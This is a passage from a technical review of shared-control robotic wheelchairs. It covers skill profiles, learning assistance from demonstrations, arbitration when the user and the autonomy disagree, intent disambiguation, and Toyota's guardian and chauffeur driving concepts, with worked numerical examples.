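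Later wheelchair work uses body signals mainly to manage exertion. *PulseRide* (Zahid, Scott and colleagues, 2025) adds motors to a manual wheelchair, and a trained controller controls when they push and for how long. The user steers and stops the chair. To keep the user working moderately hard, the chair pushes less when the user is under-exerting. In a preliminary test with ten people, the largest individual increase in time spent in the moderate heart-rate zone was 71.7 percent, compared with a manual chair. Muscle contraction fell by an average of 42 percent on slate and 25 percent on carpet. Each user first needed more than 20 minutes of calibration and training.

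*ROS 4 healthcare* (Manríquez-Cisterna, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents software that connects body sensors to robots and demonstrates it on a powered chair that slows down when the user's heart rate is high. The paper points out that some wearables send data in batches through the manufacturer's servers. Data sent this way may be good enough for a daily fatigue record, but it is useless in the three seconds before the chair in the test cases has to brake.

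Neither system determines how much to rely on the user's steering. Heart rate is weaker evidence for that than for exertion, because a calm person can still steer toward a doorpost. Mental workload might be a better signal, but it also depends on the input device. *Characterizing eye gaze and mental workload for assistive device control* describes sip-and-puff driving as mentally, and often physically, taxing. A chair with one workload threshold for everybody would therefore treat many sip-and-puff users as permanently overloaded, so the software needs a baseline for each person.

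### Two parties adapting to each other

An adaptive chair measures its user's skill while it is helping, so the help can hide the user's errors. Suppose the user's hand wanders by 15 degrees and the chair averages the two commands with α, the weight on its own command, at 0.8. The chair's heading then wanders by only 3 degrees. If a door allows about 4 degrees, software that judges skill by the chair's path would rate the user as able to get through unaided and withdraw the help, and the chair would hit the doorpost at the next door.

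Joystick movements aren't a reliable measure of a user's skill either, because assistance can make a novice look like an expert. *Assessment of Joystick control during the performance of powered wheelchair driving tasks* (Sorrento, Archambault and colleagues, 2011) compared 10 experienced users with 13 novices. Experienced users turned the chair round in a tight space with about 2 joystick movements, while novices needed about 10. But *Collaborative control in human wheelchair interaction reduces the need for dexterity* found that assisted driving through doorways also takes fewer corrective movements.

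The Rome patients' scores are ambiguous in the same way. The 84-year-old man's own commands averaged 48 percent efficiency when he drove alone and 74 percent when he had a quarter share of control. Fernández-Carmona and colleagues suggest that patients notice the chair going the right way and begin to agree with it. The score is also higher for commands close to the chair's present heading, so the same push scores better when the chair is already on course. Under either explanation, software that treated 74 percent as a sign of skill might have raised his share to 50 percent, the level at which he had failed.

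People need time to adapt as well. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) studied people controlling two robot arms remotely. The assisted groups reported more physical fatigue during the first task, which the paper attributes to learning how the help behaved. The trials were also too short for the system to adapt fully to each person. If a wheelchair changed its help while the user was still learning how it behaved, the user would be trying to learn something that kept changing.

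Updating the level of help slowly keeps one bad command from having much effect. Urdiales and colleagues did this by basing the help on the user's efficiency over a shifting time window. The drawback is a late response when someone tires suddenly. Restoring help quickly and withdrawing it slowly, as Carlson's factor does, makes sense if the main danger is a collision, but if the autonomy often has the wrong goal, this approach prolongs the misdirected help.

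A therapist could also limit k to a range, say 25 to 75 percent, so that a mistaken profile could not leave the user without help or take away nearly all of their control.

The most direct guard is an unassisted probe, in which the chair switches off everything except emergency stopping for a short stretch and records how the user drives. The stretch has to be difficult, because Sorrento and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of joystick movements between experts and novices in simple tasks such as a 90-degree turn. Difficult stretches also make probes riskier. When the woman in Rome drove alone and kept pushing towards the door frame, the chair's safeguard mode had to block her dangerous commands. Probes also produce results slowly. If someone passes through 20 doorways a day and one in ten is a probe, the chair collects ten results in five days. Ten results only roughly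 indicate the person's success rate, so it makes sense to update a skill profile over weeks.

### Lost skill and help as training

According to Urdiales (2011), too much help may cause users to lose their remaining skills, while too little may leave them unable to finish the drive. A chair that takes over at every doorway gives the user no practice at driving through them. Help also reduces the incentive to try, and Xi and Shino cite earlier research showing that too much assistance leads people to stop making an effort.

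Their experiment gives some support to the claim about effort. Seven of the ten volunteers kept adjusting their steering as the software adapted, while three kept the same pattern and relied on the software. Some of these three still felt that they controlled the chair. The participation reward didn't prevent this reliance because it measures the weight the software gives to the user's command, not the effort behind it, so a user can earn as much by holding the stick still as by steering carefully.

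That is reliance within a few short sessions, which is different from losing a skill. Neither Xi and Shino nor Fdez-Carmona and colleagues tested how well people drove unaided before and after a long period of assisted driving. *Collaborative control in human wheelchair interaction* warns that assistive devices could cause a user's abilities to deteriorate, but it bases this on the finding that drivers needed less dexterity while they had help. The risk is plausible, but its size for wheelchair users is unknown. Without assistance, the woman who couldn't get past the door frame would have had hardly any practice.

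If the help is meant to train the user, the chair should withdraw it as the user improves. Xi and Shino suggest increasing the penalty on help with turning only, to give a user more practice at steering. With a weighted average, the pace of withdrawal needs care. In the doorway example, the user's heading can be off by 4/(1 − α) degrees. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the allowed error from 20 to about 13 degrees, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 cuts the error only from 4.4 to 4. A therapist who reduces α in equal steps therefore tightens the steering requirement most at the start.

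Withdrawing help is the wrong plan for someone with a progressive disease, whose share of control may have to shrink over the years however much they practise. The chair can't determine from a falling score whether the user needs more practice or more help, so a clinician has to decide.

### The three test cases

In the wrong-goal case, a low skill score leaves the user less able to correct the mistake. With the efficiency scores worked out earlier for this case (0.53 for the user and 0.67 for the autonomy), the result depends on k as follows:

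| User's factor k | α | Heading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.30 | 21° left | Grazes the post |
| 50% | 0.56 | 13° left | Hits the post |
| 25% | 0.79 | 6° left | Hits the post |
| 10% | 0.92 | 2° left | Goes through the door |

All of these users have to steer further to reach the desk. The user at 75 percent needs only a modest correction, while the user at 10 percent would end up in the next room without correcting course.

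The profile can also make the error worse while it is happening. Fdez-Carmona and colleagues measure directness against the planner's goal, so steering to the desk counts as bad driving. If the prototype scores 0.80 here and k changes linearly with the difference in scores, the user's 0.53 lowers k from 50 to about 37 percent, and the heading moves from 13 to 9 degrees left. The chair steers more towards the door because the user is steering away from it. A heart-rate trigger can do the same if the user becomes alarmed at going the wrong way.

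A low score helps when the user's hand has slipped and they do want the door. A profile that records frequent spasms would justify a strong pull for that person, but it can't show whether this particular push to the left is a spasm.

Carlson's factor hinders a user who wants to push the half-closed door open. The software blocks their commands, so the chair stands still while they keep pressing, and all three measures rise. This brings the obstacle avoidance to full strength while the user is still trying to touch the door.

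Unlike a trigger that must react at once, a slow profile can wait to see where the user ended up. If the chair reached the desk, the software can score the drive with the desk as the goal and count the push to the left as good steering. This works only if the help was weak enough to let the user get there. If the help took the chair through the door instead, the software counts the user's attempt to reach the desk as an error.

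## Learning from demonstrations when and how to help

A skill profile compares a user with other drivers, but the designer still has to decide how the chair should use that comparison. Demonstrations can inform part of that decision. Software can learn from recorded driving how to drive a stretch of a route, how much freedom that stretch allows, or when a human helper would step in.

Poon, Cui and colleagues, in *Learning from Demonstration for Locally Assistive Mobility Aids*, recorded sensor readings and driving inputs while an able-bodied expert drove, and used them to provide short-term assistance without a map. Schettino, Santos and Mercorelli (2025), in *Investigating Learning Assistance by Demonstration for Robotic Wheelchairs*, object that a user with impaired hand control may steer so differently from the expert that the software can't match the two. A system that learns how much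 freedom to give the user, or how to help, doesn't need to match them.

### Variation as permission

*Using Machine Learning to Blend Human and Robot Controls* (Goil, Derry and Argall, 2013) starts from the idea that if demonstrators drive a stretch in many different ways and all succeed, a user can safely vary their driving there too. Where every demonstration looks the same, there is probably little room to vary.

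1. A demonstrator drives a simulated wheelchair through doorways with a game controller, six times in each of four layouts.
2. The software records the distance to the nearest obstacle on the left, in front and on the right, together with the forward speed and the turning rate.
3. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the recorded points as a sum of bell curves, in this case three. For any set of distances and speed, the model gives the average turning rate and its variance. The software uses only the variance.
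4. During assisted driving, a path planner proposes a command towards a point 1 m beyond the door. The chair averages the two forward speeds equally and blends the turning rates with a weight that depends on the variance.

Written as the autonomy's share, the weight is

α = 1 − e^(−|q − u|/σ)

Here q and u are the user's and the planner's commanded turning rates, and σ is three times the learned standard deviation. Goil and colleagues tried multiples of one, two and three and preferred the results with three.

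Suppose the planner wants to go straight and the user asks for a left turn of 0.3 radians per second. With invented standard deviations, the result is:

| Place | Standard deviation in the demonstrations | α | Turning rate of the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, far from the door | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Close to the door | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Between the posts | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

The user therefore has most of the control in the open and almost none between the posts. Under this formula, the user can pull the turning rate away from the planner's by at most 0.37σ, which happens when the two requested rates differ by exactly σ. Larger differences have less effect. Close to the door, a request for 0.15 would have turned the chair at 0.055, faster than the request for 0.3 did.

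In simulation, Goil and colleagues tested the method by steering hard to one side before, inside and after a doorway. The chair never collided. After the doorway, the method gave the user more control than a rule based on distance to obstacles did. In the open space before the doorway, it gave the user less. The demonstrations had concentrated on different ways of leaving the doorway and varied little on the approach, and the software treated that lack of variety as a lack of room. Goil and colleagues note that more demonstrations would correct this, but that collecting them for every kind of place would not scale.

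The software learns separate variances for left and right turns, so that plenty of room on the left doesn't permit a right turn into a wall. But it chooses the variance by the planner's direction. If the planner turns left, away from a wall, and the user steers right, towards it, the chair applies the large left-turn variance, and only the size of the disagreement limits the user.

### A helper who takes over

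Soh and Demiris (2013), in *When and How to Help*, trained software on a human helper's interventions. The helper watches someone drive and takes over with a wireless joystick when necessary. From these demonstrations, a classifier learns to estimate the probability that the helper would take over now, and a regression model learns to predict the command the helper would give. Both use Gaussian processes, the method Hüntemann used for user models. Their inputs are the user's command, the chair's speed and turning rate, and laser distances in 15 directions, with a short memory of recent values. If the probability reaches 0.5, the predicted command replaces the user's.

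To imitate an impairment, the software capped right turns at 0.15 radians per second. Soh and Demiris tested the system first with a simulated driver and then with 12 able-bodied people on a real children's wheelchair. The average lap times were:

| Condition | Simulated driver | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 34.6 s | 48.5 s |
| Cap, no help | 59.1 s | 76.7 s |
| Cap, human helper | 40.5 s | 44.6 s |
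| Cap, learned help after one demonstration | 42.6 s | 56.1 s |

Like the human helper, the software assisted at the two sharp right turns but not during gentle ones, so one demonstration was enough to teach it when this driver needed help.

The participants drove the four laps in the order shown, so practice may account for some of the gain. Their lap with the human helper was even faster than their lap without the cap. The impairment was unusually simple, because it was constant and never obscured where the driver wanted to go. A clinician could have dealt with a weak right turn by changing the joystick settings.

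### Two linked joysticks

A takeover leaves the user with no control while it lasts. Kucukyilmaz and Demiris (2015), in *One-shot Assistance Estimation from Expert Demonstrations for a Shared Control Wheelchair System*, had the helper share control continuously through a second joystick, linked to the user's by force. Each person feels the other's push. Virtual springs join both sticks to a shared point, which sets the chair's command, and another spring pulls that point towards the centre. All the springs are equally stiff, so once they settle

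command = (user's stick + helper's stick) / 3

The blended command is an equal-weight average of the user's and helper's commands, reduced by a third. The helper's influence depends on how far she moves her stick, not on the blending weight α. The software learns to predict her stick position from the user's commands, the chair's motion and the laser readings.

In the 2015 experiment, one person drove 12 laps. Kucukyilmaz and Demiris discarded the first, trained the model on the second and compared its predictions with the helper's commands on the other ten. The predictions followed the helper's commands well, but the model never drove the chair.

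It did in a larger study, *Learning Shared Control by Demonstration for Personalized Wheelchair Assistance* (Kucukyilmaz and Demiris, 2018), which tested 24 able-bodied people. Half drove with the human helper throughout. The others each drove one lap with her, and the software then replaced her with a personal model trained on that lap. Everyone drove a figure-of-eight course, where the models were trained, and an easier rectangular one.

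The learned help kept the chair about as far from obstacles as the human helper did, but laps took significantly longer. The robot's commands were jerkier and more forceful than the human helper's, while the users' joystick movements were smoother. Participants couldn't tell whether a person or a program was assisting them. Turning off the force feedback at their joystick made no significant difference to lap times or clearance.

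Kucukyilmaz and Demiris treated the human helper as the ideal and included no condition without help. Their study therefore shows how closely the software imitated her, but not whether either kind of help was better than none.

### New courses and other drivers

Schettino and colleagues used simulation to test whether help learned on one course works on another. Their simulated drivers had distorted steering, and a simulated helper supplied the command that the driver would have given without the distortion. A neural network predicted the helper's turning rate from two seconds of laser readings and user commands.

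The network seemed to keep improving when tested on the training course, but its errors began to rise on a separate course because it had learned features of the first course's walls. Training on the same amount of data, drawn from two courses, reduced the errors on a new one. The earlier wheelchair studies tested on the training course or in the same room, so their results give little evidence of how the help would work in another building.

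On a new course, the better-trained network cut one impaired driver's average lap time from 326 to 248 seconds. A driver with no impairment averaged 179 seconds. The share of time spent getting clear of collisions fell from 23 to 4 percent. The method helped drivers with all five impairments tested, though not equally.

Then Schettino and colleagues swapped two drivers' models. Both drivers did worse than without any help. Their laps were 36 and 31 percent longer, and the chair often went into the wrong rooms. The swapped help still reduced the time spent on collisions, probably because both networks had learned to use the laser readings to avoid walls.

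One of these drivers tended to overshoot forward-left turns, and the other pulled to the right when trying to go straight. A network that has learned to cancel a pull to the right will push left, which is wrong for somebody without that pull. A model could also stop fitting the person it was trained on, for example if a new medicine reduces their tremor. The simulator can't yet represent impairments that change, and its drivers don't adapt to the help, whereas real people do.

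### A user who wants the desk

Suppose the helper's demonstrations for one user contain only door passages. The user's hand often drifts left, and the helper steers the chair back to the centre line each time. Later, the user wants to go to the desk and points the stick 30 degrees left. The laser readings, speed and stick position all match the training data, so the software takes over and drives through the door. With linked joysticks, if the model pushes straight ahead as far as the user pushes left, the chair heads 15 degrees left and hits the doorpost.

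Goil and colleagues' system is better protected because it helps only after the user presses a button, so someone who wants to go to the desk can leave the button alone. If they press it and then change their mind, a lack of variety in the demonstrated approaches makes it harder to steer away. With the values in the middle row of the earlier table, the chair would turn only about 7 degrees in three seconds, even if the planner didn't steer back.

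A common reply is that a model can measure its own uncertainty and hand control back when a situation is unfamiliar. This doesn't help the user whose hand often wanders, because everything the software measures is familiar even when the user's intention is new. The approach is more likely to help a user whose hand never strayed left in training, but the published systems would need changes to use it.

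- In Soh and Demiris's model, the predicted probability of a takeover tends to 0.5 far from any training data, which is exactly their threshold. The predicted command there tends to zero, so a takeover would stop the chair. A threshold of 0.8 would leave the user in control, but would also withhold help in familiar places whenever the model was only moderately sure.
- Kucukyilmaz and Demiris's model also predicts a command near zero in unfamiliar situations. The springs treat this as a centred stick, so the chair moves at a third of the user's command, half of what it would do if the helper agreed. This may be one reason for the slower laps.
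- Goil and colleagues' variance can't signal unfamiliarity at all. Each of the three bell curves has a fixed variance, and the combined value never exceeds the largest of them. It measures how much the demonstrators varied, not how little the software knows.

Schettino and colleagues' network outputs a single turning rate with no measure of uncertainty. Even a well-designed handover to the user has a drawback, because the first narrow lift a user enters is unfamiliar to the software but may also be where that user most needs help.

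### Whose judgement the chair copies

The recordings show when the helper stepped in, but not whether the user needed help. If a nervous helper takes control 1.5 m before every door, the data contain no examples of the user correcting a bad approach within that distance. The software learns to take control there too, which prevents the user from showing that the help is unnecessary.

Kucukyilmaz and Demiris found signs of such copying in their 2018 study. When the helper was restrained during the demonstration lap, the model predicted less help than she later gave, and when she was dominant, it predicted stronger help. The same person helped every user, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee she was consistent. She was told to help only when driving looked dangerous, yet they conclude that she was active for about half of the driving, with users who had no impairments. Some of this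 activity may have come from the springs, which would pull her stick along to about half the deflection of the user's if she relaxed her grip. The software would record that movement as assistance.

Copying a human helper can also change the timing of help. In Soh and Demiris's simulation, the predicted probability of help began to rise well before the helper took over. They describe this as anticipation, but with a low threshold, the chair would intervene earlier than the person it imitates.

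Helpers also have different aims. Soh and Demiris give the example of a therapist teaching a child to drive, who has to avoid frustrating the child or making them dependent. A carer in a hurry would step in sooner, and the recordings don't show which aim a model is copying. According to Argall, users of assistive devices overwhelmingly prefer to give up as little control as possible, so they may not welcome a cautious helper's habits, even safe ones.

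Schettino and colleagues' simulator has a button that the driver presses to ask for help. The driver's judgement is therefore the training signal for when to help, but the driver must be able to recognise the need for help and press the button reliably.

In reinforcement learning, the system learns from a reward instead of a helper's demonstrations, as in Xi and Shino's virtual-reality corridor, so it depends on the designer's judgement rather than the helper's. Schettino and colleagues cite a shared-control method by Reddy and colleagues that also learned from a reward, and whose developers tested it on a simulated impaired driver before involving people. Among the recent learned systems, *Robot Trajectron V2* and Schettino and colleagues' network have steered only in simulation. PulseRide's trained controller has run on a real chair, but it doesn't steer.

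## When user and autonomy want different things

Any method of inferring the user's goal will sometimes be wrong, and the user will then steer against the chair. The software has to treat that steering as either a correction or a mistake.

### One input, two intentions

The wrong-goal and slipped-hand cases are an instance of a general argument:

1. The software observes the user's input and the surroundings, but not what the user intends.
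2. The same input can come from a steady hand with a new goal or from an unsteady hand with the expected one.
3. A fixed rule that uses only the input and the surroundings treats these two people alike, so it fails one of them.
4. Which failure is worse depends on the user and on the hazard.

Filtering the user's input more heavily removes more noise but can also suppress input that reflects a real change of mind. *Robot Trajectron V2* calls this the action-noise dilemma.

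The limit on what the software observes is partly a design choice. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, acknowledge that more sensors could improve goal inference, but leave them out to keep the assistance cheap and close to the manual system people already use. An eye tracker or a microphone would supply more evidence, but a user may look at a desk without wanting to go there.

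A single reading can fit both intentions, but a longer record often fits only one, because a spasm passes. If the user's hand constantly pulls left, however, waiting doesn't help, and the software needs a model of that person. *Robot Trajectron V2* points out that people steer better when they concentrate and worse when they tire, so a model fitted in the morning may be wrong by evening.

The argument therefore rules out a perfect rule only for software that reacts to the present moment. Software can tell the two people apart by waiting, using a model of the individual user, or asking directly. But the chair keeps moving while the software waits, someone has to collect the user's driving data to build the model, and a question takes the user's attention.

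### How long to wait before giving way

One response is for the chair to yield once the user has opposed it for long enough. A simple model gives this time. Suppose that slips last T seconds on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, while a deliberate push continues. Let r be the number of leftward pushes that begin as slips divided by the number that begin as decisions. Let L be the harm of obeying a slip divided by the harm of overriding a deliberate command.

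After t seconds, a fraction e^(−t/T) of slips are still going on, so the odds that this push is a slip are r·e^(−t/T). The two expected harms are equal when r·e^(−t/T)·L = 1, which gives

t = T × ln(r × L)

If r × L is less than 1, the chair should yield at once. With invented values and slips that last one second on average, the waiting times are:

| Situation | Slips as common as deliberate turns | Slips ten times as common |
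|---|---|---|
| Open room, where overriding the user is three times as bad as obeying a slip | None | 1.2 s |
| Beside a step the sensors may miss, where obeying a slip is 17 times as bad | 2.8 s | 5.1 s |

The chair in the test cases has three seconds before it must brake, so it can't wait 5.1 seconds. Slowing to half speed as soon as the disagreement starts would extend the time to about 7.5 seconds. If time runs out, the chair has to stop.

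Stopping lets the user try again, but the same conflict will recur when the chair moves off unless the software also lowers the probability it assigns to the original goal. Stopping is also a poor default halfway across a road.

Some systems use the size of the disagreement instead of its duration, and return control when the user's command differs enough from their own. *Robot Trajectron V2* argues that a command beyond the threshold need not be intentional and that designers have no theoretical basis for choosing the threshold. A spasm, for example, can easily produce a large command. Duration is better for ruling out a brief slip, but T and r have to be measured for each user, and L has to be chosen by judgement.

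The evidence that yielding works comes mainly from robot arms, such as the one in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment. Unlike a wheelchair, an arm that heads for the wrong object doesn't carry its user along.

### Asking the user

A question can provide evidence much faster than steering. Suppose the chair asks "Door?" and registers the user's answer correctly nine times in ten. One answer then changes the odds by a factor of nine, which in the earlier Bayes example would take two joystick readings from a user with a steady hand, or about twelve from one with a tremor.

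*Robot Trajectron V2* cites early studies suggesting that requiring people to state their intentions is inefficient. Wheelchair users often choose their path as they go, and some find it difficult or impossible to state a goal. Asking is easier to justify if the chair does it only during a conflict. The choices must also include "neither", because otherwise a user who wants something else has no correct answer.

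### Moving to reveal the goal

Active disambiguation means that the software arranges for the user's next input to be more informative. Gopinath and Argall applied it to a real robot arm controlled by a joystick or a head array. Neither device can control every dimension of the arm's movement at once, so the user switches between modes that each control some of them. If two cups stand side by side, moving the arm sideways reveals much more about which one the user wants than moving it up or down.

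When the user presses a button, the software simulates movement in both directions along each dimension and predicts how its probability estimates would change. It scores each dimension by how high the top probability gets, the gap between the top two, how far apart all the probabilities are, and how quickly they would continue to diverge. It then switches to the mode with the highest total. The user can still switch to another mode.

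Eight people tried the feature in reaching and pouring tasks. It significantly reduced button presses with the head array. With the joystick, participants made fewer manual switches, but the presses needed to request help cancelled out the gain. Completion times did not differ significantly. Participants succeeded in 92.5 percent of trials with the feature and 97.9 percent without it, and nearly all the failures came in the harder pouring task. Some participants switched out of the suggested mode before moving the arm, so the software learned nothing from those switches.

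The robot can also move itself to a more informative position. Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022), in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, score each nearby position and control mode s by

D(s) = I(next input; goal) − λ × (expected distance to the goal)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much the next input is expected to reduce uncertainty about the goal. The second term favours positions near the likely goals, and λ sets its strength.

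A small turn of the wheelchair could make the user's next command more informative about their goal. Suppose the desk and the door are equally probable and the user steers with switches. While the chair faces the door, a user who wants the door presses "forward" 90 percent of the time and "left" otherwise. A user who wants the desk presses "forward" 60 percent of the time, because they can turn later. The next press gives 0.09 bits of information about the goal on average. If the chair slows and turns 15 degrees to the left, the desk is on its left and the door on its right. If users then press the correct side 90 percent of the time, one press gives 0.53 bits, and the estimated probability of one goal rises to 0.9 whichever side they press.

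This turn also points the chair at the doorpost, so the chair must not keep driving while it waits. An ongoing spasm would produce a wrong answer that looks certain.

Nine people tested the method by taking turns with a simulated point robot, which they controlled with a sip-and-puff device. When the robot was uncertain of the user's goal, it moved to a position meant to help it identify that goal. In the comparison condition, it moved towards the most probable goal instead. The informative moves significantly reduced mode switches, turns and completion time, but workload ratings did not differ significantly. Participants felt that the robot identified their goal faster with informative moves but helped them towards it more effectively in the comparison condition. A wheelchair user might dislike a detour more, because they have to ride along.

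The University of Colorado Boulder project *Shared Autonomy for Teleoperation* also adds information-gathering to a robot's motion planning. As with the point robot, the user controls the machine from outside.

### When no known goal explains the steering

Steering towards an unlisted goal can make a listed one look almost certain, because the software rescales its probabilities to add up to 1. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, therefore measure how well each goal explains the input by itself. For each goal, they estimate a confidence

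β = t·k / (2(λ + extra cost))

Here t is the number of updates so far, k is the number of dimensions in the command, and λ is a different constant from the one in the previous formula. The extra cost is how much worse the user's route so far is than the best route to that goal. The software picks the most likely goal and gives the user a share of control equal to min(1, 1/β), so the user has full control if β is 1 or less.

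An invented wheelchair example shows how this method distinguishes a new goal from a shaky hand, and where it fails. The door is the only known goal. The chair has followed the joystick for 1 m, over four updates, and each command has two dimensions. The cost is the distance travelled, measured in units of 6 cm, and λ is negligible.

| Steering over the first metre | Extra distance to the door | User's share |
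|---|---|---|
| Steadily towards the desk | 24 cm | About 100% |
| Towards the door, wandering 15° to either side | 3 cm | 14% |
| Towards the door, wandering 30° to either side | 13 cm | 56% |
| Towards the door, wandering 40° to either side | 23 cm | 97% |

The user who wants to reach the desk regains control, even though the desk is not among the software's known goals. But the user whose hand wanders by 40 degrees also loses nearly all assistance. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely noisy user heading for a known goal can look like someone with a new one.

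Eleven people tested the method by using a keyboard to control a simulated robot arm. When the goal was known to the software, the method did about as well as a blend whose weight depended on the distance to the goal. When the goal was unknown, it required significantly less effort and produced smaller errors than that blend. Its performance was then about the same as with no assistance, which is the desired result for a system meant to yield to the user.

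Low confidence can also prompt the software to learn. Participants demonstrated each unfamiliar task five times, and the software added the tasks to its list of goals, which reduced participants' effort on later attempts. Before learning, participants rated every method poorly, including the one that returned control to them, because it still left them with a difficult task.

In the pouring task, the distance-based blend scored well on a measure of smooth, economical motion because it forced people towards the wrong goal and kept them from pouring. If a wheelchair trial measured only smoothness, a blend that steered users to the wrong destination could also score well.

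A wheelchair can also help without guessing the user's goal. *AvE* (2020) proposes assistance that increases the user's empowerment, defined as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states they can reach. A user whose chair can go four ways has 2 bits of empowerment, and one whose chair is wedged against a doorpost and can only reverse has 0. Keeping the chair away from the post would therefore help users with many different goals. But desks and lifts also leave few ways out, so a chair that always preserved options would resist taking its user to them.

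### When the chair should insist

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) argues that a robot's response should depend on whether the user is willing to adapt. In its example, a person steers a robot arm towards one of two bottles while the robot calculates that the other is the better choice. The robot should keep moving towards the better bottle if the person is willing to switch, but comply if they keep steering towards their own choice, because refusing could reduce trust and lead people to stop using the robot.

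This applies more naturally to a wheelchair's route than to its destination. The software may detect more room on one side of a table, but it has no better information than the user about whether to go to the desk. Overriding the user's choice of destination would require somebody else, such as a carer, to have restricted where the user may go.

A user who agrees to change course and one who is too tired to object may also produce the same input.

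### Users who cannot push back

Yielding to sustained opposition works only if the user can sustain it. Suppose a sip-and-puff user turns the chair 15 degrees to the left with one puff and then rests for two seconds. If the autonomy turns it back at 10 degrees per second, the chair faces the door again before the next puff, even though the user has clearly objected.

A rule that requires 1.2 seconds of continuous opposition before yielding to the user excludes someone who can hold a puff for only half a second. Counting separate inputs in the same direction would suit this user better, and several puffs are less likely to come from one spasm. A person whose condition causes repeated spasms would still need a different threshold.

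When the opposition stops, the software may interpret this as agreement. Different systems treat silence in very different ways:

| System | What happens when the user gives no input |
|---|---|
| SmartWheeler with joystick assistance | The chair stops |
| SmartWheeler after the user has put a goal on the map | The chair continues to the goal |
| Jiang and colleagues' simulated wheelchair | The chair continues forward until the user pulls the stick back |
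| Gopinath and colleagues' turn-taking robot | After 1.5 to 2 seconds, the robot takes a turn that the user cannot interrupt |
| Gopinath and Argall's arm | The belief gradually returns to equal probabilities, so the assistance weakens |

In the turn-taking system, users can rest for as long as they like before giving their first command. After that, the robot takes control when they pause. This gives people a break from a tiring interface, but a user who runs out of breath mid-correction gives up control unintentionally. On a wheelchair, they would then have to wait for the robot's turn to end.

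Letting the belief fade is more cautious. If the software ignores the chance that the user changes goals, Gopinath and Argall's equation gives

p(t) = 1/n + (p₀ − 1/n)·e^(−t/τ)

where p₀ is the belief when the input stops, n is the number of goals, and τ sets how quickly the belief fades. In their system, assistance stops when the belief in the top goal falls to 1.2/n. With two goals and a starting belief of 0.9, this takes 2.8 seconds if τ is 2 seconds and about 14 seconds if τ is 10. The short setting withdraws help from someone who needs three seconds between puffs. With the long setting, a chair moving at 0.5 m/s could follow a wrong guess for 7 m.

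Whatever the value of τ, a lack of input doesn't show what the user wants. A safer design would stop the chair when there is no input unless the user has explicitly chosen a destination, as Ghorbel and colleagues did with SmartWheeler's two modes. During a disagreement, a single "no" switch could also temporarily remove the proposed goal from the list, so the user could refuse it with one action instead of having to keep opposing the chair's motion.

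### Other systems that act on a guess

The same problems occur in other forms of shared autonomy, where people and software control a machine together. Recent studies have mostly used robot arms, simulated robots and remotely operated machines, so they provide evidence about how these failures happen, not how often they happen in wheelchairs.

Software may rely too heavily on predictions made before the user acted, which probably hindered the monkey in the *Robot Trajectron V2* experiment. The paper also warns that software trained to imitate people can learn associations unrelated to success. If a demonstrator always passes a particular plant on the way to the door, the software may treat the plant as evidence that the user wants the door.

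The autonomy can assist strongly even when it is unsure of the user's goal. Gopinath and Argall's robot arm gave the autonomy its maximum share of control, 70 percent, once the estimated probability of one goal passed 1.4/n, where n is the number of possible goals. With five objects on the table, that threshold is 28 percent, so a guess made at the threshold would be wrong 72 percent of the time if the probabilities were accurate. Blending like this relies on the user to correct the robot.

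Missing goals are a wider problem for robots that do many jobs. Even a vision-language model that suggests goals can omit the right one, so these robots also need a way to return control to the user, as Zurek and colleagues' method does.

Users can refuse more easily when the software must wait for permission, as *Casper* does, because the robot stays where it is if they don't respond. A wheelchair could also wait for permission before entering a doorway, but the user would have to confirm each time.

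Unlike a moving chair, a program that drafts a message or fills in a form can usually show its work and wait, so it has less reason to act on an uncertain guess. But it has to choose among many more possible goals than a chair in a room with one door and one desk, and its user may not notice that it chose the wrong one until after it has acted.

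## Guardian and chauffeur automation in cars and in wheelchairs

Carmakers also have to decide whether the person or the automation should have final control, and Toyota Research Institute (TRI), Toyota's research arm, has named two approaches. A guardian lets the person drive and steps in to prevent a crash, while a chauffeur does the driving.

In its white paper on automated driving, Toyota (2020) describes Chauffeur as technology for people who cannot or choose not to drive. While it operates, the person has no driving role and doesn't have to take over if something fails. Chauffeur is similar to Levels 4 and 5 on the scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise constantly.

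Guardian automation is for people who drive themselves. Ryan Eustice of the Toyota Research Institute said that it doesn't really map onto the SAE scale, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*. The SAE levels describe which tasks the automation performs, whereas a guardian may do nothing for hours and then steer and brake for two seconds.

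Toyota Research Institute ran both guardian and chauffeur modes on one research car with the same sensors and cameras. A car therefore needs much the same equipment to guard its driver as to replace them. A wheelchair that only slows down needs much less equipment, because it only has to detect obstacles a few metres ahead.

### Blended envelope control

Toyota calls Guardian's method blended envelope control. Toyota Research Institute (2019) compares it to a modern fighter jet, in which the pilot's stick doesn't move the control surfaces directly. A computer translates the pilot's intent thousands of times a second into motion that keeps the aircraft stable and within safe limits, which form the envelope.

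In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), Pratt explains how guardian automation should feel in a car. Most of the time, the driver feels fully in control. When the car nears the edge of its safety envelope, the software starts nudging it back towards a safe corridor. He stresses that control does not switch abruptly between driver and machine.

A joystick filter that passes on the safe command closest to the user's works on the same principle. The main difference is that a wheelchair command usually counts as safe if the chair can still brake to a halt, whereas a car may have no room to stop. In one of Pratt's demonstrations, a vehicle emerges from behind parked cars too suddenly for braking alone, so Guardian warns the driver, swerves into the next lane, and then moves back to avoid an obstruction there. In a re-creation of a real three-car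 crash in California, the best option was to accelerate away.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the tyres can accelerate the car at 7 m/s² in any direction, and the car has to move 3 m sideways to miss an obstacle. Braking to a stop from a speed of v m/s takes v²/14 metres. The swerve takes 2√(3/7) ≈ 1.3 seconds at any speed, so it covers about 1.3v metres.

| Speed | Road needed to stop | Road needed to swerve |
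|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 7 m | 13 m |
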